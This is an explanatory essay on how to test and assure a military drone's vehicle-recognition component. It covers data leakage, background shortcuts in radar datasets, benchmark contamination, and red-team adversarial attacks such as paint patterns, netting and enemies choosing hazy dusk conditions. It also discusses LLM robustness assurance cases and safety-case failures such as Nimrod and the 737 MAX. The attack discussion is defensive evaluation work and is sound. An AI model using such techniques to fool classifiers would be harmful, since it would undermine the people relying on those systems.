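The duplicates had little effect on the total scores. When Barz and Denzler replaced them with new pictures, the average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which describes image models trained on a far larger collection, reports that removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely affected the results. The effect is also small in the drone calculation, where a 10% overlap moves the bound from 0.10% to 0.11%. A reviewer should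 ask how large the overlap is before rejecting a test. The overlap could be much larger in military footage than in CIFAR, because a single flight can produce thousands of frames of the same few vehicles.

Other sciences have had more serious trouble. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews from 17 fields, which together found errors in 329 papers. All 20 reviews reported leakage, a flaw in how researchers gather, split or process data that makes a model look better than it is. They sorted the flaws into eight types, including duplicates, test data older than the training data, and test samples from the same people or places as the training samples. They did not sample papers at random, so the count of 329 cannot show how common such errors are in science as a whole.

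The closest of these fields to the drone is satellite imaging, where one review found that training and test samples were not independent in all 17 papers it examined. Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predicted civil wars with complex models. Once they corrected the leakage, these models did no better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They add that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Similarly, a reviewer can't find leakage in the drone's tests from the test report alone, and also needs the lists of training and test files.

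Hardening is especially prone to producing good results on the training data that don't carry over to new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained image models on freshly generated attacks. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while results on attacked training images kept improving. On ImageNet, further training raised the error rate from 62.7% to 85.5%. Rice and colleagues write that this decline "cannot be detected on the training set". Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, describe the same pattern of almost no errors on attacked training images and disappointing results on new ones. A red team that attacks vehicles from the drone's training data could therefore report steady progress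 while the component was getting easier to fool on vehicles outside that data.

Developers can also leak test data without training on them. A hardening method called TRADES seemed to be a clear advance on the standard method, with an error rate of 43.4% under attack. That figure came from the version of the model that did best on the test set during training. When Rice and colleagues chose the standard method's best version in the same way, its error rate was 42.3%. They then set aside 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop training. With a smaller network, this gave an error rate of 46.9% on the test set, against 46.7% when they used the test set to decide. In that case, avoiding the leak raised the error rate by only 0.2 points.

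### Recognising the background

In the late 1990s, DARPA and the US Air Force's research laboratory released MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Researchers have used it for more than 25 years, and neural networks now score about 99% on it. The training and test sets overlap even if no test image is a copy of a training image, because the ground around each vehicle looks much the same in both.

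*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers first warned of this weakness in 2004 and 2005. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces the weakness partly to the contrast between vehicle and ground, which is similar in the training and test images. It also reports that large models still learned the background after researchers randomly altered that contrast.

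Shaya's result shows that the background is enough to pass the test, though a network that can see the vehicle may use the vehicle too. In an earlier experiment that Shaya cites, researchers removed the background from the test images given to an ordinary trained classifier. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as far as when they masked the vehicle.

A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, so guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones.

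| What the network could see | Accuracy on held-out images from the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding the background raised accuracy on new scenes by 8 points, so the background was misleading the network there. Even with the background hidden, accuracy fell from 94.7% on familiar scenes to 30.8% on new ones, so most of the drop had other causes. One of the two training scenes contained only 11 of the 40 vehicle types. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so the figures for familiar scenes may also be too high.

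Training on more radar data didn't remove the problem. SARATR-X, trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 79.2% on MSTAR with the vehicles removed, about 6 points higher than the network trained on ordinary photographs. Both scored 99.1% with the vehicles visible, so the usual test didn't reveal this difference.

The drone's developers could make the same mistake if they filmed military trucks on a training ground and civilian ones on a public road. To check, they can train a copy of the component on images in which every vehicle is covered by a square of the same size, then test it on images from the test set covered in the same way. If the squares varied with the size of the vehicle, the copy could learn from that. If the copy does much better than guessing, a component could pass the test without recognising a vehicle.

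### Test sets that anyone can download

A model's training data may already include a public test set before a military project begins. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a recent example. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, in August 2024, and developers throughout the industry used it to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that the test was "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a different one.

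Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the audit behind this decision in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so scores on the set are now hard to interpret.

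The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, has 731 public tasks. The best models went from solving 23.3% of them to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI, which has since audited that test as well. Much of the rise may be real, because models improved quickly, but we can't tell how much from the public score alone.

If the drone's component started from a public model, its training data may include published aerial footage that the testers also used. The developers may not know this, because they didn't collect the public model's training data. Testing on footage that the military filmed itself after the public model's release avoids this risk.

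### Splitting the data and locking part of it away

The main remedy is a sequestered test set, which the developers never see and nobody reuses after a fix. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the common practice of setting aside 10% to 30% of the data for testing. The developers can receive part of that data, and the rest can form one or more independent sets for outside testers.

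Keeping the test images secret doesn't help if they are frames from clips the developers already have. The testers should split the data by whole clips, flights, places and dates before anyone trains on them and, where possible, keep the images from one camera out of training. Then a test image can't have a near-duplicate in the training data, and a component that has learned the look of one road has no advantage on another. The Department of Defense guidebook calls for training and test sets that are statistically similar, but warns that if they are too similar, the test won't show how the system performs in new conditions. For the drone, both sets can have the same mix of vehicles and weather but come from different flights.

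Splitting the data by place leaves few places to test. If the drone's component makes no mistakes at five new sites, and the testers count each site as one observation, they can conclude at 95% confidence only that it makes mistakes at fewer than 45% of sites. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 sites without a mistake. New sites may also be harder than the places where the drone will fly, so the failure rate there can be higher than in the operational profile. The fairest report gives separate results for familiar and new places.

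Viewing angle matters as well. Shaya trained networks on radar images from some heights and tested them on others, with the amount of training data fixed. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on images from that angle. On new angles, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. A drone test whose training and test images all come from one flying height would miss this kind of loss.

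For the adversarial leg, the red team should hold out whole families of attack. If the developers harden the component on 40 paint patterns and keep 10 others for the test, it may resist the 10 only because they resemble the 40. A better test would use a different family, such as netting, that was left out of the hardening entirely. If the component fails and the developers then train it on netting, the red team needs another family for the next test. Few families are available for any one adversary bound, so the red team soon runs out.

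### Keeping a log and paying for fresh samples

The keeper of the test set should log every use of it. Each entry should give the date, the version of the component, who ran the test, what the developers learned, and whether any test images later went into training. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a similar record, the model info sheet, in which researchers must argue in writing that each type of leakage is absent. A log records only the uses that people admit to, so the keeper also needs to control access to the files. The reviewer can compare the log with the dates of the training runs. If the component failed a test, was retrained, and then had a clean result on the same images, that is a clear sign that the developers used the failures to harden it.

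After a fix, the component needs to be tested on a new random sample. Even fresh samples provide weaker evidence if the developers can retest as often as they like. A component that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests of 2,995 images each, even if the changes between tests don't improve it.

The testers can correct for this by making each new attempt harder to pass. They might allow a 2.5% chance of a lucky pass on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, 0.625% on the third, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. For a claim of 1 in 1,000, those three attempts require 3,688, 4,380 and 5,073 images. This correction also depends on the log, because without it nobody knows which attempt this is.

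### When data are too scarce to hold back

The drone's developers may object that all of this is impractical, because images of enemy vehicles are hard to get, analysts who can label them are busy, and the component can't learn from images held back for testing. A component trained on every image may well be better, even if nobody can show how good it is.

The objection is partly right. Suppose the developers have only 3,000 labelled images and set aside 900 for testing, the most that usual practice suggests. If the system has no failures on 900 independent images, that supports a failure rate of at most 0.33%, more than three times the claimed 0.1%. But training on all 3,000 and then testing on them supports no figure. The loss from holding images back can also be small. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 images and did almost as well as before, although they had 50,000 in total.

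Cross-validation uses every image for both training and testing. The developers divide the clips into five groups and train five copies of the component, each on four groups, then test each copy on the group it hasn't seen. This way, all 3,000 images serve as test images once. However, the results describe five copies trained on less data, and none of them is the component that will fly. Whether evidence about one version of a model carries over to another is a separate question.

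Another way to save data is to reuse a sequestered set but tell the developers only "pass" or "fail". Suppose they can submit at most five versions and must stop at the first pass. When they build the third version, all they know from the test is that the first two failed, so they can't tailor it to particular images. A version that is worse than claimed passes with probability at most α, so the chance that at least one of five such versions passes is at most 5α. With α at 1%, one set of 4,603 images covers all five attempts at 95% confidence. Using a fresh set of that size for each attempt would take 23,015 images.

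This works only if the developers learn nothing else. If someone tells them that the component struggles with pickup trucks, they can tune the next version to the test set, and the calculation no longer holds. Even the number of failures can be too much information, because the developers can keep the changes that lower it. The test set also has to stay separate from any footage the developers collect between attempts.

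Fresh images are often easier to get once the drone is flying. The developers could fly it on trial, with a human identifying the vehicles and nobody relying on the component. Monitoring needs a daily sample of 50 vehicles anyway, and that would give them 3,000 fresh images in 60 days. This won't help much with vehicles that appear only in war, and vehicles from the same convoy still wouldn't count as independent.

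If the developers can get only 300 independent vehicles that the component hasn't trained on, a test with no failures supports a claim of at most about 1 failure in 100. The programme office can decide whether that rate is good enough when an operator checks every label.

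## Finding where each leg relies on the other

Two sound test reports can still leave a gap between them if each team assumes that the other has dealt with something. A reviewer can look for such gaps by sorting the inputs that the component could receive into four regions:

- Ordinary inputs arrive as often as the operational profile predicts.
- Attacks inside the bound are alterations that the adversary bound allows, such as paint on a twentieth of a truck's upper surface.
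- Attacks outside the bound are alterations that it leaves out, such as a tarpaulin over half the truck.
- Picked inputs are ordinary and unaltered, but an enemy has chosen them because the component often gets them wrong. An example is a convoy that moves only at dusk.

The table shows what the drone's two test reports might contain for each region.

| Region | Statistical report | Adversarial report |
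|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 | "See statistical report" |
| Attacks inside the bound | "See adversarial report" | At most 1 failure in 20 |
| Attacks outside the bound | "Deliberate concealment: see adversarial report" | "Tarpaulins are normal on trucks: see statistical report" |
| Picked inputs | "Enemy tactics: see adversarial report" | "No alteration: see statistical report" |

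Every entry sounds reasonable, but the last two rows contain no failure rate. A reviewer who reads one report at a time will probably miss this.

### An enemy who alters nothing

Suppose the component fails 9% of the time in the hardest 1% of conditions, say at dusk in haze, and 0.01% of the time elsewhere. Its average failure rate is

0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000999

The average failure rate is just under 0.1%, so the statistical claim is true. An enemy who moves only in hazy dusk raises the failure rate to 9%, about ninety times the average, without altering any vehicles.

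The adversarial claim doesn't rule this out, even though its bound covers an enemy who leaves the vehicle alone. The claim limits failures on a(x), where x is drawn at random from the operational profile D, but an enemy who waits for dusk chooses x himself.

A test with no errors doesn't rule it out either. About 30 of the drone's 3,000 random images would come from the hardest 1% of conditions. If all 30 were labeled correctly, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in those conditions is at most 9.5%.

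If the average failure rate is p, the rate in a share s of conditions can be as high as p/s, up to 100%. With an average of 1 in 1,000, the failure rate could be 10% in the hardest 1% of conditions and 100% in the hardest 0.1%. The adversarial cap of 1 in 20 is also an average, so a paint pattern could work every time in 5% of conditions without exceeding it.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe the simplest version of this problem, the test set attack. The attacker submits an unaltered input and hopes the model gets it wrong, or keeps submitting unaltered inputs until it does. They found that well over fifty papers on defences gave the attacker a randomly drawn starting point and allowed only a limited change to it. The usual robustness score is therefore an average over the data, "not a worst case guarantee".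 Many of the defences also raised the error rate on unaltered images, which made the models more vulnerable to the test set attack.

Gilmer and colleagues also collected examples from users of a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users with no apparent expertise in machine learning had fooled it with barely staged photographs of objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone.

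Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument. In his view, the volume of inputs that a model gets wrong usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat the errors. By that reasoning, dusk is a weakness for the drone only if the enemy discovers it, though the enemy might guess it because people also see badly at dusk.

Including enemy convoys at dusk in the operational profile helps the statistical leg only if the profile has the right share of them. If 2% of vehicles appear in hazy dusk instead of 1%, the average failure rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the claimed limit. If the enemy's response raises the share to 30%, the average is 2.7%. The developers fix the profile before the enemy has seen the drone, so they can't know how the enemy will respond.

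Testers can measure the weakness directly with the method in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024), which estimates a model's average loss over the worst-served group that makes up at least a given share of the data. The tester first chooses the attributes that define the groups, which for the drone might be time of day, haze, flying height and vehicle type. The tester then trains a second model on part of the test data to predict the component's errors from those attributes. On the rest of the data, the tester averages the predicted errors over the given share of cases where they are highest, and corrects for mistakes in the second model.

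Attributes need to be considered together. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts doses of a blood-thinning drug. Its errors differed much more between combinations of age and race than the separate figures for age and race suggested. A drone component might likewise cope with dusk or haze alone, but not with the two together.

The method can also start from the highest acceptable failure rate and find the smallest share of conditions that is sure to meet it. In the drone example, with a limit of 5%, that share is about 1.8%. Any group of conditions at least that common has an average failure rate of 5% or less, but an enemy who keeps to rarer conditions may push the rate above 5%.

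The result depends on the attributes the testers choose. If mud on the vehicles causes the errors and nobody recorded mud, the method averages over muddy and clean vehicles. A test without errors also gives the method nothing to analyze, so the testers would need errors from development trials or a graded score, such as the probability the component gave to the correct label.

### Claims with a hidden premise

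Other gaps are harder to see because the claim contains a number. Each of the invented claims below has a premise that a reviewer could easily overlook.

When testers report that the component resisted 95% of attacks, they have often attacked only the vehicles that it labels correctly before any alteration. The 95% then leaves out the component's ordinary mistakes, on the premise that the statistical leg has shown them to be rare. They are rare on average, and including them raises the failure rate under attack only from 5% to 5.1%. In hazy dusk, however, the component gets 9% of vehicles wrong even without an attack. If attacks fool it on 5% of the rest, the failure rate is 13.6%.

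Hardening can make this premise false. Dong and colleagues hardened a component that recognises road signs for a small ground robot. On test images, its mean average precision, a standard detection score from 0 to 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. A resistance figure that counted only the signs the component still recognised would not reflect this loss.

Suppose one leg rests on the result "no failures on 3,000 images, after excluding 40 suspected manipulations." This assumes that the 40 images were attacks and that the adversarial leg covers them. But a filter for strange images will also remove hazy ones, which the component is more likely to get wrong. If the component mislabelled 12 of the 40, the failure rate on the full sample of 3,040 is 0.39%, nearly four times the claimed limit. The red team makes its own attacks, so it may never see the excluded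 images.

The same problem arises if the component can decline to label a vehicle. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), a proposal for a public contest, addresses this by requiring defenders to achieve high accuracy and high coverage (the share of inputs the model answers) on ordinary data while making no confident mistakes on adversarial inputs. For the drone, the testers should count every sampled image and treat a missing label as a failure, unless another part of the assurance case covers what the operator does with unlabelled vehicles.

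A test in which a component changes its label on only 2% of vehicles under attack is evidence of correct labelling only if the original labels were right. Dong and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that labels every input a dog, which is perfectly robust but useless.

Even testers who compare the component's answers with the correct labels usually take those labels from the unaltered images. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) explains that researchers choose the size of the change so that the altered image keeps its original class, because paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. Any mistake in the statistical leg's labels therefore carries over to the adversarial leg. If the red team tries 100 patterns on a vehicle that the analysts mislabelled, all 100 results will be wrong.

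Suppose the component met both requirements in simulation. If the simulated haze is thinner than real haze, both legs will look too good for the same reason, so their agreement is no reassurance. Dong and colleagues tested an underwater robot's vision in a simulated tank. They argue that simulation is acceptable only if its realism is justified, it covers a wide range of scenarios, and some testing is also done in the real world.

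An argument may claim that the component refers unusual images to the operator. Suppose a strict setting of the detector refers 90% of painted trucks, but also 5% of ordinary vehicles. A looser setting refers only 0.5% of ordinary vehicles, but only 40% of painted trucks. If the adversarial report quotes the 90% and the statistical report quotes the 0.5%, both figures are accurate, but no drone can have both because they come from different settings.

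An argument may claim that a component "made no errors on 3,000 images and resisted every attack." If the developers tested version 4 for errors, then hardened it and tested the resulting version 5 against attacks, the claim may be true of neither version. Hardening can increase errors on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues' hardened model misclassified 16.3% of unaltered test images, compared with 8.5% for the ordinary model. Developers can also mix up versions by accident. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, lists mistakenly testing a different version among the ways test evidence can fail to support a claim.

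### A reliance that the argument declares

One leg can properly use evidence from the other if the reliance is explicit and its assumptions are listed. Dong and colleagues meet both conditions in their reliability assessment model, which uses robustness evidence in estimating a classifier's ordinary failure rate.

They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell i, they estimate Op_i, the probability that an input in use falls in that cell, and λ_i, the probability that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong. To estimate λ_i, they sample many slightly different inputs within the cell and count the errors. The overall failure rate is then

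λ = Σ Op_i × λ_i

The dusk calculation has the same form, with two very large cells. An enemy who chooses the conditions changes the weights Op_i but not any λ_i.

Dong and colleagues' first example is a set of points on a square, which they divide into 250 × 250 cells. The estimated failure rate is 0.30% when all cells have equal weight and 0.49% when the weights come from the operational profile, because the errors cluster near the border between the classes, where inputs are also common. Photographs have far too many possible cells, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the profile from those and test a random sample of cells.

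The estimate rests on seven numbered assumptions. The right-hand column shows how each could fail for the drone.

| Assumption | How it could fail for the drone |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different correct labels are always some distance apart, and the data show how far | An army truck and the civilian model it is based on look nearly the same from above |
| The data match the operational profile | The developers collected equal numbers of each vehicle type |
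| Every input in a cell has the same correct label | One cell contains both kinds of truck |
| The classifier does better than guessing in every cell | It labels every ambulance military |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Real haze changes an image in particular ways, unlike random noise |
| The estimates for different cells and their weights are independent | A single gap in the training data affects many cells |
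| The choice of which cells to test is the main source of uncertainty | The profile itself is a rough guess |

Dong and colleagues admit that the second assumption may not hold in practice, that the fourth is strong and that independence is hard to justify. Because they state their assumptions, a reviewer can trace the consequences. For example, when a cell has no labelled data, they take the classifier's own majority answer as correct, so they count a classifier that is wrong throughout the cell as right. This may help explain why their estimate of 0.49% is so far below the 1.8% error rate they measured on test points.

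The assumption about even spread matters just as much. Hardening nearly doubled the CIFAR-10 model's error rate on unaltered images. The estimated failure rate still fell from 31.5% to 9.7%, because the estimate also counts noisy versions of each image. The lower figure is relevant only if the component will meet that kind of noise in use.

The model covers only ordinary use, because it measures how often random changes cause errors. Dong and colleagues leave the security part of their argument undeveloped. A gap like this does little harm, because anyone who reads the argument can see that it still needs filling.

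### Two published arguments

The four regions also help check other people's assurance arguments. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) gives two example cases, one for language models that work with code and one for those that work with ordinary text. It defines an attack as any input that may lead to unintended output, including an innocent user's request that goes wrong.

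That definition includes all four regions, which hides the cells that the evidence leaves blank. The text case covers common attack patterns and the filters meant to stop them. It gives no failure rate for ordinary requests and doesn't address plain requests that a user has picked because the model handles them badly.

Other parts of the two cases are more open about their limits. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues include counterclaims, such as that the filters may miss some attacks, and they expect some attacks to succeed. They limit the work to models that nobody trains further, because more training would require new evidence. They leave open whether refusing a legitimate request counts as a failure, which is the same problem the drone has with unlabelled vehicles.

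Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical insulin pump with no machine learning. Part of their argument divides the risk of excess insulin into doses the patient commanded and doses the patient didn't command. Some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, so an attacker could forge one. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the definition of a commanded dose may not make clear which side a forged command belongs to. If the engineers on each side leave forged commands to the other, neither side covers them.

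### Repairing the joined claim

Hawkins and colleagues recommend keeping a separate confidence argument beside the safety argument. For each assertion in the safety argument, whether it concerns a step of reasoning, a piece of context or a piece of evidence, the confidence argument should give the reasons to believe it, the remaining gaps in knowledge and the reasons those gaps are tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest checking whether several lines of argument share the same gap. Covering every assertion in a large argument may not be practical, so they advise starting with those that contribute most to reducing risk.

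For the drone, the reviewer can list the shared assumptions and name an owner for each, as with the adversary bound.

| Assumption | Leg that relies on it | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analysts' labels are correct | Both | Head of the labelling team | Ground reports on a random sample of vehicles |
| The detector in service has the tested setting | Both | Software manager | Settings read from drones in the field |
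| The list of hard conditions is complete | Adversarial | Flight-test manager | Error rates by condition from trial flights |
| The enemy stays inside the bound | Adversarial | Intelligence officer | Threat assessment with an expiry date |

Hawkins and colleagues give four ways to deal with a gap. Developers can change the system's design, limit how people use it, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. For hazy dusk, the design change might be adding an infrared camera, and the limit on use might be ignoring the component's labels. More testing helps only if the failure rate in those conditions is unknown. If it is already known to be 9%, more images will only confirm it.

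The reviewer then fills in the table of regions again, this time leaving no cell blank and allowing no entry that refers to another report.

| Region | Claim | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 | 3,000 fresh random images with no failures | Test manager |
| Attacks inside the bound | At most 1 failure in 20 in every listed condition | Adaptive attacks, repeated in each condition | Red-team leader |
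| Attacks outside the bound | No claim; operators stop using the labels after a confirmed case | Daily check of 50 vehicles | Intelligence officer |
| Picked inputs | At most 1 failure in 20 in every listed condition | 59 random images per condition with no failures | Flight-test manager |

"No claim" is an acceptable entry because a commander can plan around it. For picked inputs, ten conditions require 590 images. The component has to pass in every condition, so if it fails more than 1 time in 20 in any of them, its chance of passing overall is at most 5%. If its failure rate is no higher than 1 in 20 in each listed condition, an enemy can't push the rate above that by mixing them.

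Both legs must also cover the same version of the component. The developers should freeze one version, including its detector settings and any compression for the drone's processor, and record a digital fingerprint of its files in both test reports. If they change anything afterwards, the evidence can't be assumed to apply to the new version.

Some statistical evidence can carry over to a new version. Whenever the new version gets an image wrong, either the old version also got it wrong or the two versions disagree. The new failure rate is therefore at most the old rate plus the rate of disagreement. If the versions agree on about 30,000 random images, disagreement is below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the old version becomes 1.1 in 1,000 for the new one. The images don't need labels, but they must be independent, and the chance that the disagreement limit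 is wrong adds to the chance that the old limit is wrong. The method doesn't work for the adversarial leg, because agreement on random images doesn't limit disagreement on attacks that someone has searched for.

The adversarial claim also needs a new formula. Let C be the list of conditions that the enemy can choose. The claim becomes

for every attack a in A and every condition c in C: Pr[the component mislabels a(x)] ≤ q, where x is a random draw from the part of D in condition c

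Leaving the vehicle alone is one of the attacks in A, so this formula covers picked inputs as well as altered vehicles. In words, the drone's joined claim might now read:

"Version 5 of the component, at its frozen settings, mislabels fewer than 1 in 1,000 vehicles drawn from the current operational profile. In each of the ten listed conditions, it mislabels at most 1 vehicle in 20, whether the vehicle is unaltered or carries any paint or netting that the adversary bound allows. An unlabelled vehicle counts as mislabelled. The 1-in-20 limit lapses when the adversary bound expires. We make no claim about other attacks, and operators will stop using the labels if monitoring confirms such an attack."

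The component that fails 9% of the time at hazy dusk satisfied the old statistical claim, but it doesn't satisfy this one if hazy dusk is on the list. The programme office can pay for a better component or accept a higher failure limit for those conditions. It can also forbid using the labels at hazy dusk, when the enemy is most likely to move, but then it needs another way to identify vehicles.

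## What past safety-case failures show about reviewing the argument

An argument can have an owner for every claim and still fail if the owners sign for claims they haven't properly checked. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case, which the Ministry of Defence had completed the year before, listed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

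Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

### How the fatal hazard passed through three organisations

The Nimrod's cross-feed duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that crews could shut engines down and restart them in flight. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the duct ran close to fuel pipes through the bottom of a bay beside the No. 7 fuel tank. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the hot ductwork. He traced the danger to the manufacturer's design decisions to fit the duct in about 1969, add a second hot-air system in about 1979 and make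 the air-to-air refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989.

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. For the Nimrod, the manufacturer BAE Systems did the first two phases, the ministry's project team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

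The engineers recorded the danger from the duct as Hazard H73. BAE Systems left it "Open" and "Unclassified", meaning nobody had resolved it or graded its risk. Of all the hazards, 40% were "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified". Since H73 was in both groups, at least 40% but less than 70% of the hazards still needed work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The project team, which had not read the company's reports carefully, then graded the outstanding hazards itself and marked H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

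QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports. An adviser who reads nothing has no chance of finding a weakness, so s is zero in the formula for a failed attack search, and the signature leaves the doubt unchanged. The ministry may still have felt more confident, because it had paid for and received an independent opinion.

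A few hours of reading would have exposed the problem. If 40% of the entries in a hazard list are open, the chance that ten random entries are all closed is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The drone's reviewer can sample the list of conditions or the table of shared assumptions in the same way, tracing each sampled entry to its evidence. A sample this small will probably miss a single bad entry in an otherwise good list, so the reviewer should also follow up every hazard that could kill people.

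### Thirty years of safe flying

Haddon-Cave thought that a general belief had fatally undermined the work on the Nimrod safety case. The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The hazard analysis was incomplete, and people let the flying record make up for what was missing. Nobody wrote down that the argument depended on the record, so nobody asked how much the record could prove. The drone's two legs rely on each other in a similar, unstated way.

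The Nimrod's 30-year record could be much weaker evidence than its length suggests. The aircraft of 1969 had the duct but neither of the later additions. When work on the safety case began in 2001, Nimrods with all three features had flown for only about 12 years. If the fleet had refuelled in the air 500 times a year (an invented figure) during that time, it would have refuelled 6,000 times. By the zero-failure formula, 6,000 refuellings without a fire support a rate of at most about 1 fire in 2,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the fleet would lose an aircraft every four years on average.

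The record also contained warnings. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was completed, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call". According to Chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review*, the ministry did not monitor trends in fuel leaks and had no analysis of past duct failures. People were therefore trusting the flying record without having examined it.

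Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* lists the parallels Haddon-Cave drew with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, including "success-engendered optimism". On earlier shuttle flights, foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck the spacecraft, and each safe return made the next strike seem less alarming.

The drone's programme office could make this mistake after a year of trouble-free flights. It would have even less excuse, because a wrong label is usually less obvious than a fire, so a year without complaints may mean only that nobody checked the labels.

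### Fukushima and the 737 MAX

The accidents involving the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX show other failures that the drone's argument could share. Neither the plant nor the aircraft had a safety case in the strict British sense, but people relied on their safety analyses in the same way.

The tsunami at Fukushima was higher than the plant's designers had assumed. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the accident, the original design allowed for a tsunami of about 3 metres, based on waves from a Chilean earthquake in 1960. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised its estimate to about 6 metres. On 11 March 2011 the water reached about 14 metres, and the buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

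The earthquake had already cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the emergency generators had started as intended. The flood then disabled all of them except one at Unit 6. Many stood in basements, and some air-cooled generators were above the water but their electrical switchgear was below it. Without cooling, the reactor cores in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

Suppose an analyst had given each of 12 generators a 1 in 100 chance of failing and multiplied the probabilities. The analyst would have expected all 12 to fail together about once in a trillion trillion emergencies. The true figure was close to the chance of a flood above 10 metres, because every generator's safety depended on the same assumption about the sea. Likewise, two legs of an assurance argument are not independent if they share an assumption. If a drone programme doubts its assumed limit on what an adversary can do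 and adds a second model, it has the same problem if both models were hardened against the same list of disguises.

The 737 MAX shows what happens when an analysis relies on a person to compensate for a machine failure. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had an automatic function, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor measuring the angle of the airflow. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

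In a September 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's hazard assessment. Boeing had graded an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it at once. It had tested this in a simulator by making the nose go down, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. In the real aircraft, the bad reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. The Board found that on the two accident flights and an earlier flight with the same fault, none of the three crews reacted as Boeing had assumed.

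The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* says that in civil aviation the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate safety argument for their own part. It says this works because commercial flying happens in a stable, well-understood setting. But this division left a gap for MCAS. The manufacturer's analysis relied on pilots, and the airlines could not train them to deal with MCAS because the flight manuals did not explain it until after the first crash.

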